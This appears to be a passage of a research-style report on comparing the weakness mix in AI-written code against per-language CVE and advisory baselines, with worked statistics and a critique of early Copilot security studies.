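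Like TensorFlow, other widely used Python packages for science and machine learning contain a substantial share of native code. Yang and Cai (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications*, put the share at 57% in TensorFlow, 42% in PyTorch, 38% in NumPy and 23% in SciPy. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) attributes 176 vulnerabilities in five such libraries to memory errors, 78 of them in NumPy.

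Native code in a Python package has its own weakness mix, so a researcher can't simply move these flaws to the C column. Yang and Cai examined 216 bugs in the C code of Python projects, not all of them security flaws. Memory errors were the most common cause, at 29%, and the most common memory error was miscounting references. Python counts how many parts of a program refer to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. C code that handles Python objects has to update this count by hand, which C programmers don't have to do elsewhere.

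Some packages also include a complete copy of somebody else's C library. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 2% of the 100,000 most popular Python packages do this, but other packages depend on those, so the libraries affect 28% of PyPI.

One flaw in such a library can enter several profiles at once. In 2023 researchers found an out-of-bounds write in libwebp, a C library for reading images. OSV's *GHSA-j7hp-h8jx-5ppr* (2023) lists the flaw under two Rust packages that give access to libwebp and under Electron, a JavaScript package on npm for building desktop programs. Two Python packages have separate entries. OSV's *GHSA-f9pm-4g9p-6vm3* (2023) covers webp and has no CWE label, so a count of labels would miss it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1794* (2026) covers Pillow, a popular package for handling images,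 and dates from July 2026, nearly three years after the flaw became public.

Removing all 107 memory errors from PyPI would barely change the shares of most other classes. Cross-site scripting, for example, would rise only from 10.7% to 11.1%. But if the memory errors are left in, an assistant that writes ordinary Python scripts would appear to avoid a weakness that makes up 3.3% of the baseline, even though it had no chance to introduce one.

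### Language or application?

C/C++ has two SQL injection labels and PHP has 237, although SQL injection is possible in any language that can send a text command to a database. C has no built-in protection against it, so the difference must come largely from the kinds of programs people write in each language. People use C for operating systems, network tools and programs that read complicated files, and PHP for websites with databases behind them.

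PHP's profile consists largely of website flaws. Besides cross-site scripting and SQL injection, it has 203 labels for cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which another site makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend, and 139 for accepting dangerous uploaded files (CWE-434). These four classes have 1,787 labels in PHP and 487 in Python, although PHP has only slightly more reports overall (4,450 versus 3,907). Part of this gap is presumably because people write more websites and fewer data-analysis tools in PHP than in Python.

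The language may still contribute. PHP's basic output command prints text to a page unchanged, so the programmer has to remember to neutralise anything a visitor supplied. Django, a Python web framework, does this automatically in its page templates, as do some PHP frameworks. Advisory counts cannot separate the effects of PHP, the frameworks and the large number of websites. Separating them would require comparing programs that do the same job in different languages.

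A few packages also account for much of the PHP profile, so the habits of those projects influence it heavily, as those of the Linux kernel do in CVEfixes. Affected PHP packages average 4.92 vulnerabilities each, while affected npm packages average 1.75, not counting malicious ones.

There is some evidence that language affects the kinds of bugs found even when the search method is the same. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, analysed 61,444 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzing tests on open-source projects. Bugs in C, C++ and Go mostly concerned managing resources such as memory, while those in Java, Python and Rust more often concerned control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Fuzzing found all of these bugs, so a difference between fuzzing and other search methods cannot explain the pattern. The type of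 project still could, because the study compares 264 C++ projects with 35 quite different Rust projects.

Shirai and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of 729 projects in 17 languages, in which the choice of language had only a minor influence on how many defects developers fixed but was strongly associated with the type of defect. This gives some support to weakness profiles, which need only the mix of weaknesses.

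A baseline should therefore match the application as well as the language. The PyPI profile is a poor guide to an assistant that writes Python scripts for analysing spreadsheets, because those scripts produce no web pages and so can't have cross-site scripting flaws. A profile made only from Python web frameworks would be even worse for those scripts, but it would suit an assistant that builds websites.

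### The same languages in other datasets

Before their nine-language study of commit messages, Antal's group published a similar study of Python and JavaScript, *Exploring the Security Awareness of the Python and JavaScript Open Source Communities* (Antal, Keleti and Hegedűs, 2020). They searched an archive of 1.26 billion commits for messages that mentioned a CVE or CWE. They classed a project as Python if its main folder contained a file such as setup.py, and as JavaScript if it contained one such as index.js. This gave them 2,884 Python and 3,458 JavaScript commits with a known weakness class.

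Eight classes had at least 150 mentions in one of the languages. Cross-site scripting, path traversal, improper input validation (CWE-20) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) were mainly in JavaScript. Python had most of the resource management errors (CWE-399), permission problems (CWE-264) and buffer errors (CWE-119). Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) was common in both.

Only part of this can be checked against the advisories, because Akhavani and colleagues removed the labels for five of the eight classes. Such labels are common. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* found that over 16% of assignments used entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits. Removing them makes the remaining classes look larger, by amounts that vary by language.

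The two sources agree most firmly on path traversal, which makes up a larger share of labels in npm than in PyPI whether malicious packages are excluded (13.9% to 5.8%) or included (7.1% to 5.0%). Cross-site scripting matches the 2020 result only when malicious packages are excluded. Both sources also have more memory errors in Python than in JavaScript. The five memory labels total 107 in PyPI and 45 in npm.

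Antal and colleagues attributed their 2020 results to where the languages run. JavaScript commonly runs in the browser, where cross-site scripting takes effect, while Python commonly runs on servers, where they considered permission and buffer errors more relevant. This is plausible for permission errors, but native code inside Python projects better explains the buffer errors.

The 2020 figures also count commits rather than advisories. If fifty projects mention the same CVE when they update a vulnerable library, the study counts fifty commits, whereas an advisory database has one advisory. Widely used libraries therefore have more influence on the 2020 figures.

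CrossVul, a dataset built by much the same method as CVEfixes, is the natural comparison for C and PHP. *CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) collected 13,738 vulnerable files and their repaired versions from 1,675 GitHub projects, and compared the five most common weakness classes across languages. Among these five, buffer errors (CWE-119) were the most common in C files, and Shirai and colleagues report that cross-site scripting was the most common in PHP files.

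The PHP result matches the advisories closely. In Composer, cross-site scripting has five times as many labels as SQL injection, the next most common class in the table. In both datasets, C programs mostly fail by going outside a buffer, and the C results differ only because the datasets use different levels of MITRE's CWE hierarchy. Akhavani and colleagues also removed the CWE-119 label, so their leading classes in C/C++ are heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) and use after free, with 135 labels each, followed by out-of-bounds read with 126. Heap-based overflow, out-of-bounds read, out-of-bounds write and copying without checking the size all fall under CWE-119. Together they have 423 labels, three times as many as use after free.

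Finer comparisons are less reliable. Across CrossVul, out-of-bounds reads rank above CWE-119 by number of files (1,958 to 1,724) but below it by number of fixing commits (398 to 468). The weakness mix also differs by project. Out-of-bounds reads are the most common class in tcpdump, while Linux has by far the most commits for CWE-119.

Some datasets apply filters that could shift the mix further. For *REEF*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 4,466 CVEs in seven languages, excluding those with low severity scores. Any weakness class that tends to receive low scores would be underrepresented in a profile made from this data.

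Only broad patterns recur across these datasets: buffer errors in C, cross-site scripting in PHP, and more path traversal in JavaScript than in Python. Exact percentages and the order of closely related memory errors differ between datasets. Prototype pollution is as distinctive of JavaScript as any weakness in the table, but it is not among the eight leading classes of 2020. MITRE added its label, CWE-1321, only after Antal and colleagues had collected their data, so any examples they found must be under other labels.

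### Are the profiles stable over time?

Relabelling, like new labels, can change the weakness mix. GitHub's review of 2025 ranks the weaknesses in the 4,101 advisories that its staff reviewed that year, with all languages pooled. Cross-site scripting ranked first with 672 advisories, as it did in 2024 and does in the database overall. Incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), in which a program checks a user's permissions incorrectly, rose nine places to third. GitHub attributes the rise largely to its staff choosing CWE-863 instead of the broader labels CWE-284 and CWE-285.

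This would affect any repeat of the ecosystem study. Akhavani and colleagues kept CWE-863 and removed CWE-284 and CWE-285. The same authorisation flaw might therefore have been left out of the profile under its old label and included under its new one, with no change in how programmers write permission checks.

Other trends are harder to interpret. Akhavani and colleagues report that out-of-bounds writes have become less common in NuGet, and credit safer ways of selecting part of a list that Microsoft added in C# 8. But C# already checked array bounds before version 8, so the earlier flaws were more likely in native code inside the packages, and the decline may have little to do with C# itself. In C and Rust, they also found fewer recent race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations.

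Changes in who looks for flaws, and when, also affect the trend. In the 2020 study, 2,584 of the 3,458 JavaScript commits date from 2018, so its JavaScript profile mostly reflects that year. In the advisory data, Java and PHP both rise sharply in 2022, which Akhavani and colleagues suggest may reflect attention from regulators and some high-profile attacks. Part of the rise may also come from a campaign to work through older vulnerabilities, which accounted for 1,848 of the 4,579 advisories that GitHub reviewed that year. Go made up 17% of reviewed advisories in 2025, compared with 11% in the whole database, largely because GitHub went back to look for Go advisories it had missed.

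## Working out an expected count for AI-written code

To apply these profiles to an assistant that writes in several languages, an analyst works out how many weaknesses of each class its code would contain if its mistakes in each language followed that language's profile. The analyst then compares this expected count with the number actually found.

### The formula

For a weakness class *c*, such as path traversal:

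expected count of *c* = the sum over all languages of (weaknesses found in the AI code in that language × share of *c* in that language's profile)

observed-to-expected ratio = number of *c* found ÷ expected count of *c*

A ratio of 1 means the class is as common among the assistant's weaknesses as the baseline predicts, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as common. The formula treats each language separately before adding up the results, so writing a lot of JavaScript doesn't by itself raise or lower an assistant's ratio.

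This formula weights each profile by the number of weaknesses found, whereas the original proposal weights it by the amount of code. This removes the need to assume that all languages have the same vulnerability rate, but the calculation no longer uses the amount of code.

The findings and the baseline also have to be counted by the same rules. Akhavani and colleagues counted labels and left out the classes that MITRE discourages, so an analyst who uses their shares has to do the same with the AI code. If the findings come from a scanner, the analyst should also remove from the baseline any class for which the scanner has no rule. Otherwise the AI code would seem free of weaknesses that the scanner could not report.

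### An example with path traversal

Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst finds 200 weaknesses in an assistant's code, 150 in Python and 50 in JavaScript, and 20 of the 200 are path traversal. The real baseline shares for path traversal, excluding malicious packages, are 5.8% in PyPI (187 of about 3,203 labels) and 13.9% in npm (571 of about 4,121). The table also shows the result with the two languages swapped.

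| | Mostly Python | Mostly JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Python findings | 150 | 50 |
| JavaScript findings | 50 | 150 |
| Expected in Python | 150 × 187 ÷ 3,203 ≈ 8.8 | 50 × 187 ÷ 3,203 ≈ 2.9 |
| Expected in JavaScript | 50 × 571 ÷ 4,121 ≈ 6.9 | 150 × 571 ÷ 4,121 ≈ 20.8 |
| Total expected | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Found | 20 | 20 |
| Ratio | 1.27 | 0.84 |

The same count of 20 path traversal flaws looks high for mostly Python code and low for mostly JavaScript code. Merging the two ecosystems into one profile hides this difference. Path traversal has 758 of the merged profile's 7,324 labels, or 10.3%, so the expected count is 20.7 whichever language most of the code is in, and a count of 20 looks normal.

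Neither ratio is good evidence of a real difference from the expected count, though, because the count of 20 could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If the flaws occur independently, a count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31 (the 95% interval for a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events). That range includes both expected counts, 15.7 and 23.7. The same interval gives a range of 0.78 to 1.97 for the mostly Python ratio.

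With four times as many findings in the same proportions, the analyst would have 80 path traversal flaws against 62.7 expected. The interval would run from about 63 to 100, which only just excludes the expected count. So an excess of about a quarter, in a class that makes up a tenth of the findings, takes some 800 findings to detect. It may take more in practice, because flaws in AI-written code are often not independent. If an assistant reuses one bad file-handling function in thirty places, a scanner may report thirty flaws that come from a single mistake. An analyst who checks 30 classes at this level should also expect one or two to fall outside their intervals by chance.

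The interval also excludes uncertainty in the baseline. Akhavani and colleagues list 8,237 reports for npm and 3,907 for PyPI, slightly more than the label totals implied by their percentages. Subtracting the malicious packages from these larger totals leaves 4,344 and 3,389. The expected counts then fall to 14.8 and 22.5, and the ratios rise to 1.35 and 0.89. This change is small compared with the sampling interval, but it would matter in a study with thousands of findings, as would any bias in which flaws people record.

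### What the ratio cannot detect

Like a weakness profile, the ratio doesn't measure how common vulnerabilities are overall. If every weakness in the assistant's code becomes ten times as common, the analyst finds 2,000 weaknesses, 200 of them path traversal. The expected count rises to 157, but the ratio is still 1.27. The interval narrows because there are more findings, so the analyst becomes more confident in a ratio that doesn't reflect the main problem, the tenfold increase in weaknesses.

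Because a profile's shares sum to one, the expected counts for all classes add up to the number of weaknesses found. The ratios of observed to expected counts, weighted by the expected counts, therefore average 1, so even very insecure code can't have a ratio above 1 in every class.

Making the code safer can raise some ratios. Suppose the 200 findings in the mostly Python example include 23 cross-site scripting flaws, 16 in Python and 7 in JavaScript, which matches the baseline. If the assistant's developers then find a way to prevent all 23, 134 findings remain in Python and 43 in JavaScript, and the expected count for path traversal falls to 13.8. The code still has 20 path traversal flaws, but their ratio rises from 1.27 to 1.45.

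An analyst who notices that a class has disappeared can remove it from the baseline too. Without cross-site scripting, path traversal's share rises to 6.5% in PyPI and 16.2% in npm. The expected count then returns to 15.7 and the ratio to 1.27. This correction is harder when several classes have become somewhat rarer but none has disappeared, because the shares alone don't show which classes fell and which rose.

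Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the proportionate mortality ratio. They use it when they have death certificates for people in some occupation but don't know how many people worked in it. If unusually few of these workers die of heart disease, cancer makes up a larger share of their deaths, and the job can appear to cause cancer when it doesn't.

### Rates need a measure of exposure

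To detect a tenfold increase, an analyst needs to know how much code there was and how often such code normally goes wrong:

expected count of *c* = the sum over all languages of (amount of AI code in that language × baseline rate of *c* in that language)

With this formula, finding ten times as many weaknesses in the same amount of code makes the ratio ten times as high. It is hard to find the baseline rates and to choose a unit for measuring the amount of code.

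Lines are easy to count, but a rate per line makes long-winded code look safer. If a programmer and an assistant each make two mistakes on the same job, and the assistant takes 200 lines where the programmer takes 100, the assistant's rate per line is half the programmer's. Counting functions has a similar problem, since one author may split a job into five functions and another may write it as one. Counting tasks avoids this, because both authors have to produce a program that does the same thing. But it requires an experiment in which people and assistants get the same assignments, and public vulnerability records don't contain that kind of data.

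Whatever the unit, much of the code may be unable to contain the weakness being counted. For example, a function that never opens a file can't have a path traversal flaw. The ideal denominator for path traversal would be the number of places where a program builds a file name from outside input. A scanner could in principle count those places.

Few sources give vulnerability rates by language. Some studies of AI-written code report scanner alerts per thousand lines, but alerts are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Akhavani and colleagues calculate a rate per package, 0.86 for Composer and 0.15 for npm. npm has millions of packages and only 8,237 reports, so these figures are probably per hundred packages. A package is a poor unit because many npm packages are a few lines that nobody has examined, so npm's low rate doesn't show that people write safer code in JavaScript than in PHP.

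The clearest figures come from Android, which contains large amounts of both Rust and C++ code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares how often memory-safety vulnerabilities, such as buffer overflows and uses after free, occur in each language.

| | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2 | about 1,000 |
| Basis | 1 in roughly 5 million lines | historical Android data |

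The single Rust case was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Google fixed it before release but still gave it a CVE (CVE-2025-48530) so that phone makers would prioritize the fix. A rate based on one case is very uncertain. The 95% interval for a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6, which over 5 million lines means up to 1.1 vulnerabilities per million. The C and C++ figure is about 900 times even that upper limit, so chance can't explain much of the gap.

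The choice of code might explain some of the gap. An earlier post, Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022), gives the same density, more than one vulnerability per thousand lines, but only for "many" of Android's C and C++ components, with media as an example. Media code reads complicated files from untrusted sources and is among the most likely places for memory errors. People have also had longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, because most of the Rust code dates from the last few years. These differences could plausibly account for a factor of ten, but Rust's vulnerability density would still be far lower.

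The Android figures are a limited baseline for AI-written code. They cover only memory safety and don't include path traversal or missing permission checks. They also describe code that experienced programmers wrote, with code review and extensive testing, so an assistant's unreviewed C++ could have a higher rate of memory-safety flaws without being worse than an ordinary programmer's.

### A real adjustment for weakness mix

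Researchers have used the same arithmetic to study how well AI agents repair vulnerabilities. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns CVE records into repair tasks. Each task includes a working copy of the vulnerable software and a complaint written like a user's bug report. After the agent tries to fix the flaw, one set of tests attempts the attack and another checks that the software still works. Luo and colleagues gave 190 tasks, in 14 languages, to ten models running in several agent programs. The best combination of model and agent program solved 42%, though the models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better.

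The agents repaired more flaws in PHP and JavaScript than in Python and C. This could mean that they are worse at Python and C, or that the tasks in those languages involve harder types of weakness. To find out, Luo and colleagues calculated an expected rate for each language:

expected repair rate = the sum over all classes of (share of the class among that language's tasks × repair rate for the class across all languages)

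| Language | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| PHP | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Python | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| C | 23.4% | 23.7% |

The expected rates are close to the observed ones, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the mix of weaknesses explains most of the difference between languages. PHP and JavaScript have more flaws with a standard fix, while C has mostly memory errors and almost no easy tasks.

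The expected rates match the observed ones partly because both come from the same tasks. Of the benchmark's 74 CWE types, 32 appear in only one task. For these types, the repair rate "across all languages" is the rate for that task, so the prediction can't be wrong. Memory errors have a similar effect on the C figure, since most tasks with those errors are presumably C tasks. A better test would calculate the rates from one set of tasks and use them to predict the results of another.

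Success rates also varied widely between languages within a single class. For server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them, agents succeeded 85.3% of the time in Python and never in PHP. For OS command injection, they succeeded 67.6% of the time in JavaScript and 5.9% in Python. But the benchmark has only three tasks of the first type and six of the second. Luo and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model and agent program, and the percentages match 29, 23 and 2 successes out of 34. Each percentage may therefore come from a single task. If so, the gaps could reflect one difficult program and have little to do with its language.

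The same method gave mixed results for a comparison of AI software with web software. The expected repair rate for flaws in AI software was 19.4%, and Luo and colleagues report an observed rate of 19.3%. But elsewhere in the same comparison they put the observed rate at 15.5%, which would be well below the expected rate.

Adjusting for weakness type can also reverse a result. Agents did 14.7 percentage points better on flaws from outside GitHub than on those from GitHub. Many of the outside flaws were SQL injection in simple teaching projects, which is comparatively easy to fix. For SQL injection alone, Luo and colleagues found that the agents repaired 46.1% of the flaws from GitHub and 32.4% of those from elsewhere.

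All of this concerns repairing code, and skill at repair may not carry over to writing it. A bug report indicates that something is wrong and roughly where, but an agent writing a new program has no such guide to which lines need a check. Luo and colleagues' results support the idea that any comparison between languages has to include the weakness mix, but they can't supply an expected count for newly written code.

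### Writing safely and choosing a safe language

An assistant can affect security through its choice of language and through how carefully it writes in that language. Standardisation removes the effect of language choice by design. That suits someone choosing an assistant for an existing C project, but someone starting a new project may care about both effects.

With rates for people and for the assistant in every language, an analyst can split the overall difference into two parts:

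writing effect = the sum over all languages of (assistant's share of code in that language × (assistant's rate − people's rate))

language effect = the sum over all languages of ((assistant's share − people's share) × people's rate)

Here "share" means the fraction of an author's code written in the language. The table applies this to invented figures, with rates per thousand lines.

| | Share in C | Rate in C | Share in Python | Rate in Python | Overall rate |
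|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 1.0 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Assistant | 10% | 1.5 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.42 |

The assistant's rate is 50% higher than people's in both languages, but its overall rate is lower. The writing effect is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.14, and the language effect is −0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.40. They sum to −0.26, which is the assistant's overall rate of 0.42 minus people's 0.68.

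Going by the Android figures, the choice of language could have a large effect on memory errors. An assistant that made memory errors in Rust at a hundred times the rate of Android's programmers would produce 20 per million lines, still far below the historical rate of 1,000 in C and C++.

The language effect is only meaningful if people and the assistant were doing the same kind of work. If the people wrote device drivers and the assistant wrote data analysis scripts, the assistant avoided C because it was never a sensible option for those scripts, not because of good judgement.

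### Which languages do models choose?

When a programming task didn't mention a language, older models nearly always chose Python. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *LLMs Love Python*, tested eight models on such tasks and found that they used Python for 90% to 97% of them.

Twist and colleagues then asked models for the initial code of five projects for which Python is usually too slow, such as a trading platform that must react quickly, collecting 100 answers per project from each model. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust. When asked which language would be best for each project, the models ranked the language they used most first in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

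Python carries a lower risk of memory errors than C, although Twist and colleagues warn that it may bring more security risks in such projects. The results are more worrying where a model switched away from Python. For a system-level application, Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote C every time and DeepSeek-LLM wrote C++ every time, although Rust would have offered similar speed with far fewer memory errors.

These eight models are long out of date, but some newer agents have the same habit. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, carry out research projects from start to finish. They wrote Python and a few shell scripts, but no C, C++, Rust or Go, even for projects on operating system design.

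In most coding work, an assistant has less freedom than this, because the project already exists or a person has specified the language. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) studied agents building chess programs and found that a poor choice of language could multiply the cost and effort many times over. It describes that choice as still the human's to make. Data from public projects therefore reflects people's decisions at least as much as the models' preferences.

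*AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.8 million code changes by three agents on GitHub between April and October 2025. In that data, agents write less Python and more TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with extra checks before the program runs.

| Share of changed files | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 22% | 27% | 26% |
| Python | 10% | 18% | 3% |
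| C | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Rust | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

The remaining files include data, documentation and code in other languages. Differences in language mix would change each agent's baseline. Counting only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, if files in each language were equally likely to contain a weakness, the npm and PyPI shares would give an expected path traversal share of about 11% for Claude Code and Codex and 13% for Cursor Agent. The npm profile suits TypeScript because TypeScript runs as ordinary JavaScript.

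Newer projects use C and C++ even less. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compared GitHub projects created after late August 2025 with older ones. The table shows the share of projects using each language, among those with signs of a coding agent.

| Language | Older projects | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
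| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| C | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| C++ | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Robbes and colleagues suggest that Rust suits agents because its compiler gives them detailed feedback on their mistakes. They may be right, but the table has no column for new projects without agents, so it can't separate the effect of agents from a general change in which languages are popular. Many of the new projects are also tools for building or running AI agents, which few people would write in C or Java. TypeScript's rise extends well beyond these projects. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, and attributes this partly to AI.

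People do use agents for C once they have adopted them. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that among projects with AI-assisted commits, the proportion of such commits was similar in most languages, with C, C++ and Rust close to the middle. But C projects seem less likely to adopt agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 projects, found instruction files for agents in 40.8% of TypeScript projects, 32.7% of Rust projects and 13.0% of C projects.

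Agents may also change which languages people are willing to use. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month when they first used Claude Code, the average number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9 (months without any public code count as zero). About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every commit that Claude had co-written. They don't claim that Claude Code caused the increase, since a developer who has already decided to write something in Rust may install an agent to help.

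If agents do have this effect, the effect of having AI write the code is hard to separate from the effect of the language. A Python programmer who has an agent write Rust gains the protection of Rust's compiler but is less able to spot the mistakes that the compiler allows, such as a missing permission check. The move away from C and C++ very probably reduces memory errors. Whether it reduces vulnerabilities overall depends on how often other classes of weakness occur per line in Rust, TypeScript and Python, and the Android data doesn't cover those classes.

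## Copilot tested on vulnerabilities that people had already written

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Two early studies used CVE data to test how secure its suggestions were. One asked Copilot to suggest code at points where programmers had made a known mistake, and the other used CVE counts to decide which weaknesses to test. The versions of Copilot they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use both methods.

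### Cutting the file just before the flaw

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took the test cases for *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* from Big-Vul, a dataset of 3,754 C and C++ vulnerabilities from 348 projects between 2002 and 2019. Big-Vul's creators started from CVE records that link to a code repository, much as CVEfixes does, and collected 4,432 commits that fixed vulnerabilities.

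Asare and colleagues kept only fixes that changed one continuous block of lines in one file, because Copilot could write in only one place at a time. That left 2,226 commits, about half of the total. Heartbleed's fix would have been excluded because it changed two files. They then worked backwards from the most recently published flaw until they had 153, all published between 2017 and 2019.

For each flaw, the researchers took the vulnerable version of the file and deleted the faulty lines and everything after them. If the mistake was a missing line, they cut the file where that line should have been. They then opened the shortened file in an editor with Copilot running and accepted its first suggestion that contained code. They had prepared the files in a different editor so that Copilot could not see the deleted lines.

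One file handles messages for NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payment. The original programmer checked that a message included a device number but forgot to check for a target number. The missing check allows a null pointer dereference (CWE-476), in which a program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything and typically crashes. The shortened file ended at the word "if", and Copilot wrote both checks, as the real fix does.

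### What Copilot wrote

Asare and colleagues first looked for suggestions that exactly matched the vulnerable code or the fix. Three graduate students then judged whether each remaining suggestion was equivalent to either version, without knowing which version was vulnerable. A suggestion changed category if at least two of them agreed.

| Copilot's suggestion | Exact matches only | After review | Share |
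|---|---|---|---|
| Same flaw | 35 | 51 | 33.3% |
| The fix | 31 | 39 | 25.5% |
| Something else | 87 | 63 | 41.2% |

Nobody checked whether the 63 suggestions in the last row were secure. The share of all suggestions that were vulnerable could therefore be anywhere from 33%, if none of those 63 were, to 75%, if all of them were. This range assumes that the 39 fixes introduced no new flaws.

The results also varied with the age of the flaw.

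| Year published | Cases | Same flaw | The fix | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 51 | 31.4% | 15.7% | 52.9% |
| 2018 | 70 | 34.3% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| 2019 | 32 | 34.4% | 40.6% | 25.0% |

In Asare and colleagues' figures, Copilot repeated the flaw about a third of the time whatever year the flaw dated from, but it wrote the fix more often for newer flaws. This is narrower than their conclusion that Copilot was more likely to write vulnerable code when the flaw was older.

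Differences between weakness classes are based on very few cases. For integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number grows too large for the space that holds it, Copilot wrote the fix in three cases and the flaw in two. The clearest result was for improper neutralisation, a broad group that includes improper input validation (CWE-20) and the injection flaws. Copilot repeated the flaw in 10 of these 16 cases and never wrote the fix.

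The expected-count formula works here too, with the 153 human mistakes as the baseline. Improper neutralisation makes up 16 of the 153, so it should account for about 5.3 of the 51 repeated flaws. Copilot repeated 10, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If Copilot had a one-in-three chance of repeating the flaw in each of the 16 cases, it would repeat 10 or more only about 2% of the time. This suggests that Copilot is more likely to repeat this type of flaw, but with seven named groups, one could show a result this unusual by chance.

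### A baseline in which people always fail

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot only in places where a person had introduced a vulnerability, so the human failure rate was 100% and Copilot could only match it or do better. The experiment therefore cannot support their conclusion that Copilot is "not as bad as human developers" at introducing vulnerabilities.

Suppose a programmer and an assistant each get 10% of such places wrong, independently of each other. If a researcher collects only the places where the programmer went wrong, the programmer's failure rate there is 100% and the assistant's is still 10%. The assistant appears to fail a tenth as often, although the two are equally good. Even an assistant that failed 30% of the time, three times as often as the programmer, would look much better.

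The 33% figure is also not a good estimate of how often Copilot made mistakes in general. Places where a programmer had already made a mistake are probably harder than average, which would raise the figure. Copilot also had less context than the programmer, who could look at the project's other files.

The study measures how often Copilot repeated a known mistake, not whether it is less likely than a human developer to make one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code "less consistently than a human developer would". But another developer, given the same 153 files, might well have avoided many of the flaws. A fair comparison would need new programmers to complete those files, or a second set of files in which the original programmers had written safe code.

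Asare and colleagues themselves call for a study of people working with and without an assistant. Sandoval and colleagues ran one with 58 students, who wrote a linked list (a basic way of storing a sequence) in C. The students with an assistant introduced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others, according to *GenSIaC* (2025). *Beyond Passing Tests* describes another study, by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code, yet more of them thought their code was secure. In studies like these, people have a chance to write secure code, whereas a set of past CVEs includes only cases where they had failed to.

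### Had Copilot seen the answers?

Copilot's model was trained on public code from GitHub, and all 153 flaws had been public for well over a year when Copilot came out. The model may therefore have seen the vulnerable file, the repaired file or both. If it reproduced the two NFC checks from its training data, its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a new file with the same problem.

Asare and colleagues doubt that memorization fully explains the results. They cite GitHub's finding that Copilot copies passages of more than 150 characters from its training data only about 1% of the time. Most of Copilot's suggestions in their study were longer than that, yet more than half reproduced the vulnerable code or its fix. They also argue that Copilot showed no strong preference for either version.

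The 1% figure is weak evidence here because Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the opening of a real public file, which makes a model much more likely to continue from memory. In everyday use, programmers mostly ask for code that doesn't exist yet.

Memorization could also explain the pattern by year. Projects keep changing after a fix, so the version of a 2017 file that Copilot had seen might match neither the vulnerable code nor the original repair. A 2019 file would have had less time to change. Researchers could avoid the problem by using only code written after the model's training cutoff, but they would need new cases for each new model.

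### Using CVE counts to choose the tests

A year earlier, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had written their own test cases for *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They chose the weaknesses from MITRE's Top 25, a yearly list, based on CVE data, of the most dangerous types.

MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021) draws on about 32,500 CVEs from 2019 and 2020 and gives each weakness a score:

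score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of CVEs with that label, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. Severity is the average severity score of those CVEs, rescaled in a similar way. Cross-site scripting had the most CVEs, 3,564, but their average severity was 5.80 out of 10. Out-of-bounds write had 3,033 CVEs with an average severity of 8.22, so it ranked first with a score of 65.93, compared with 46.84 for cross-site scripting.

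Frequency still influences the ranking most, so cross-site scripting came second although it had the lowest average severity on the list. MITRE also warns that if a company that reports many CVEs writes mainly in C, mistakes typical of C will rank higher. The list combines all languages, so it does not show the weakness mix of any single language.

Pearce and colleagues could test 18 of the 25 weaknesses. For each one they wrote three short, unfinished programs, 54 in all, that a careless programmer might complete in a vulnerable way. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked the rest only for that weakness, using CodeQL or reading the code by hand, and did not test whether the programs worked.

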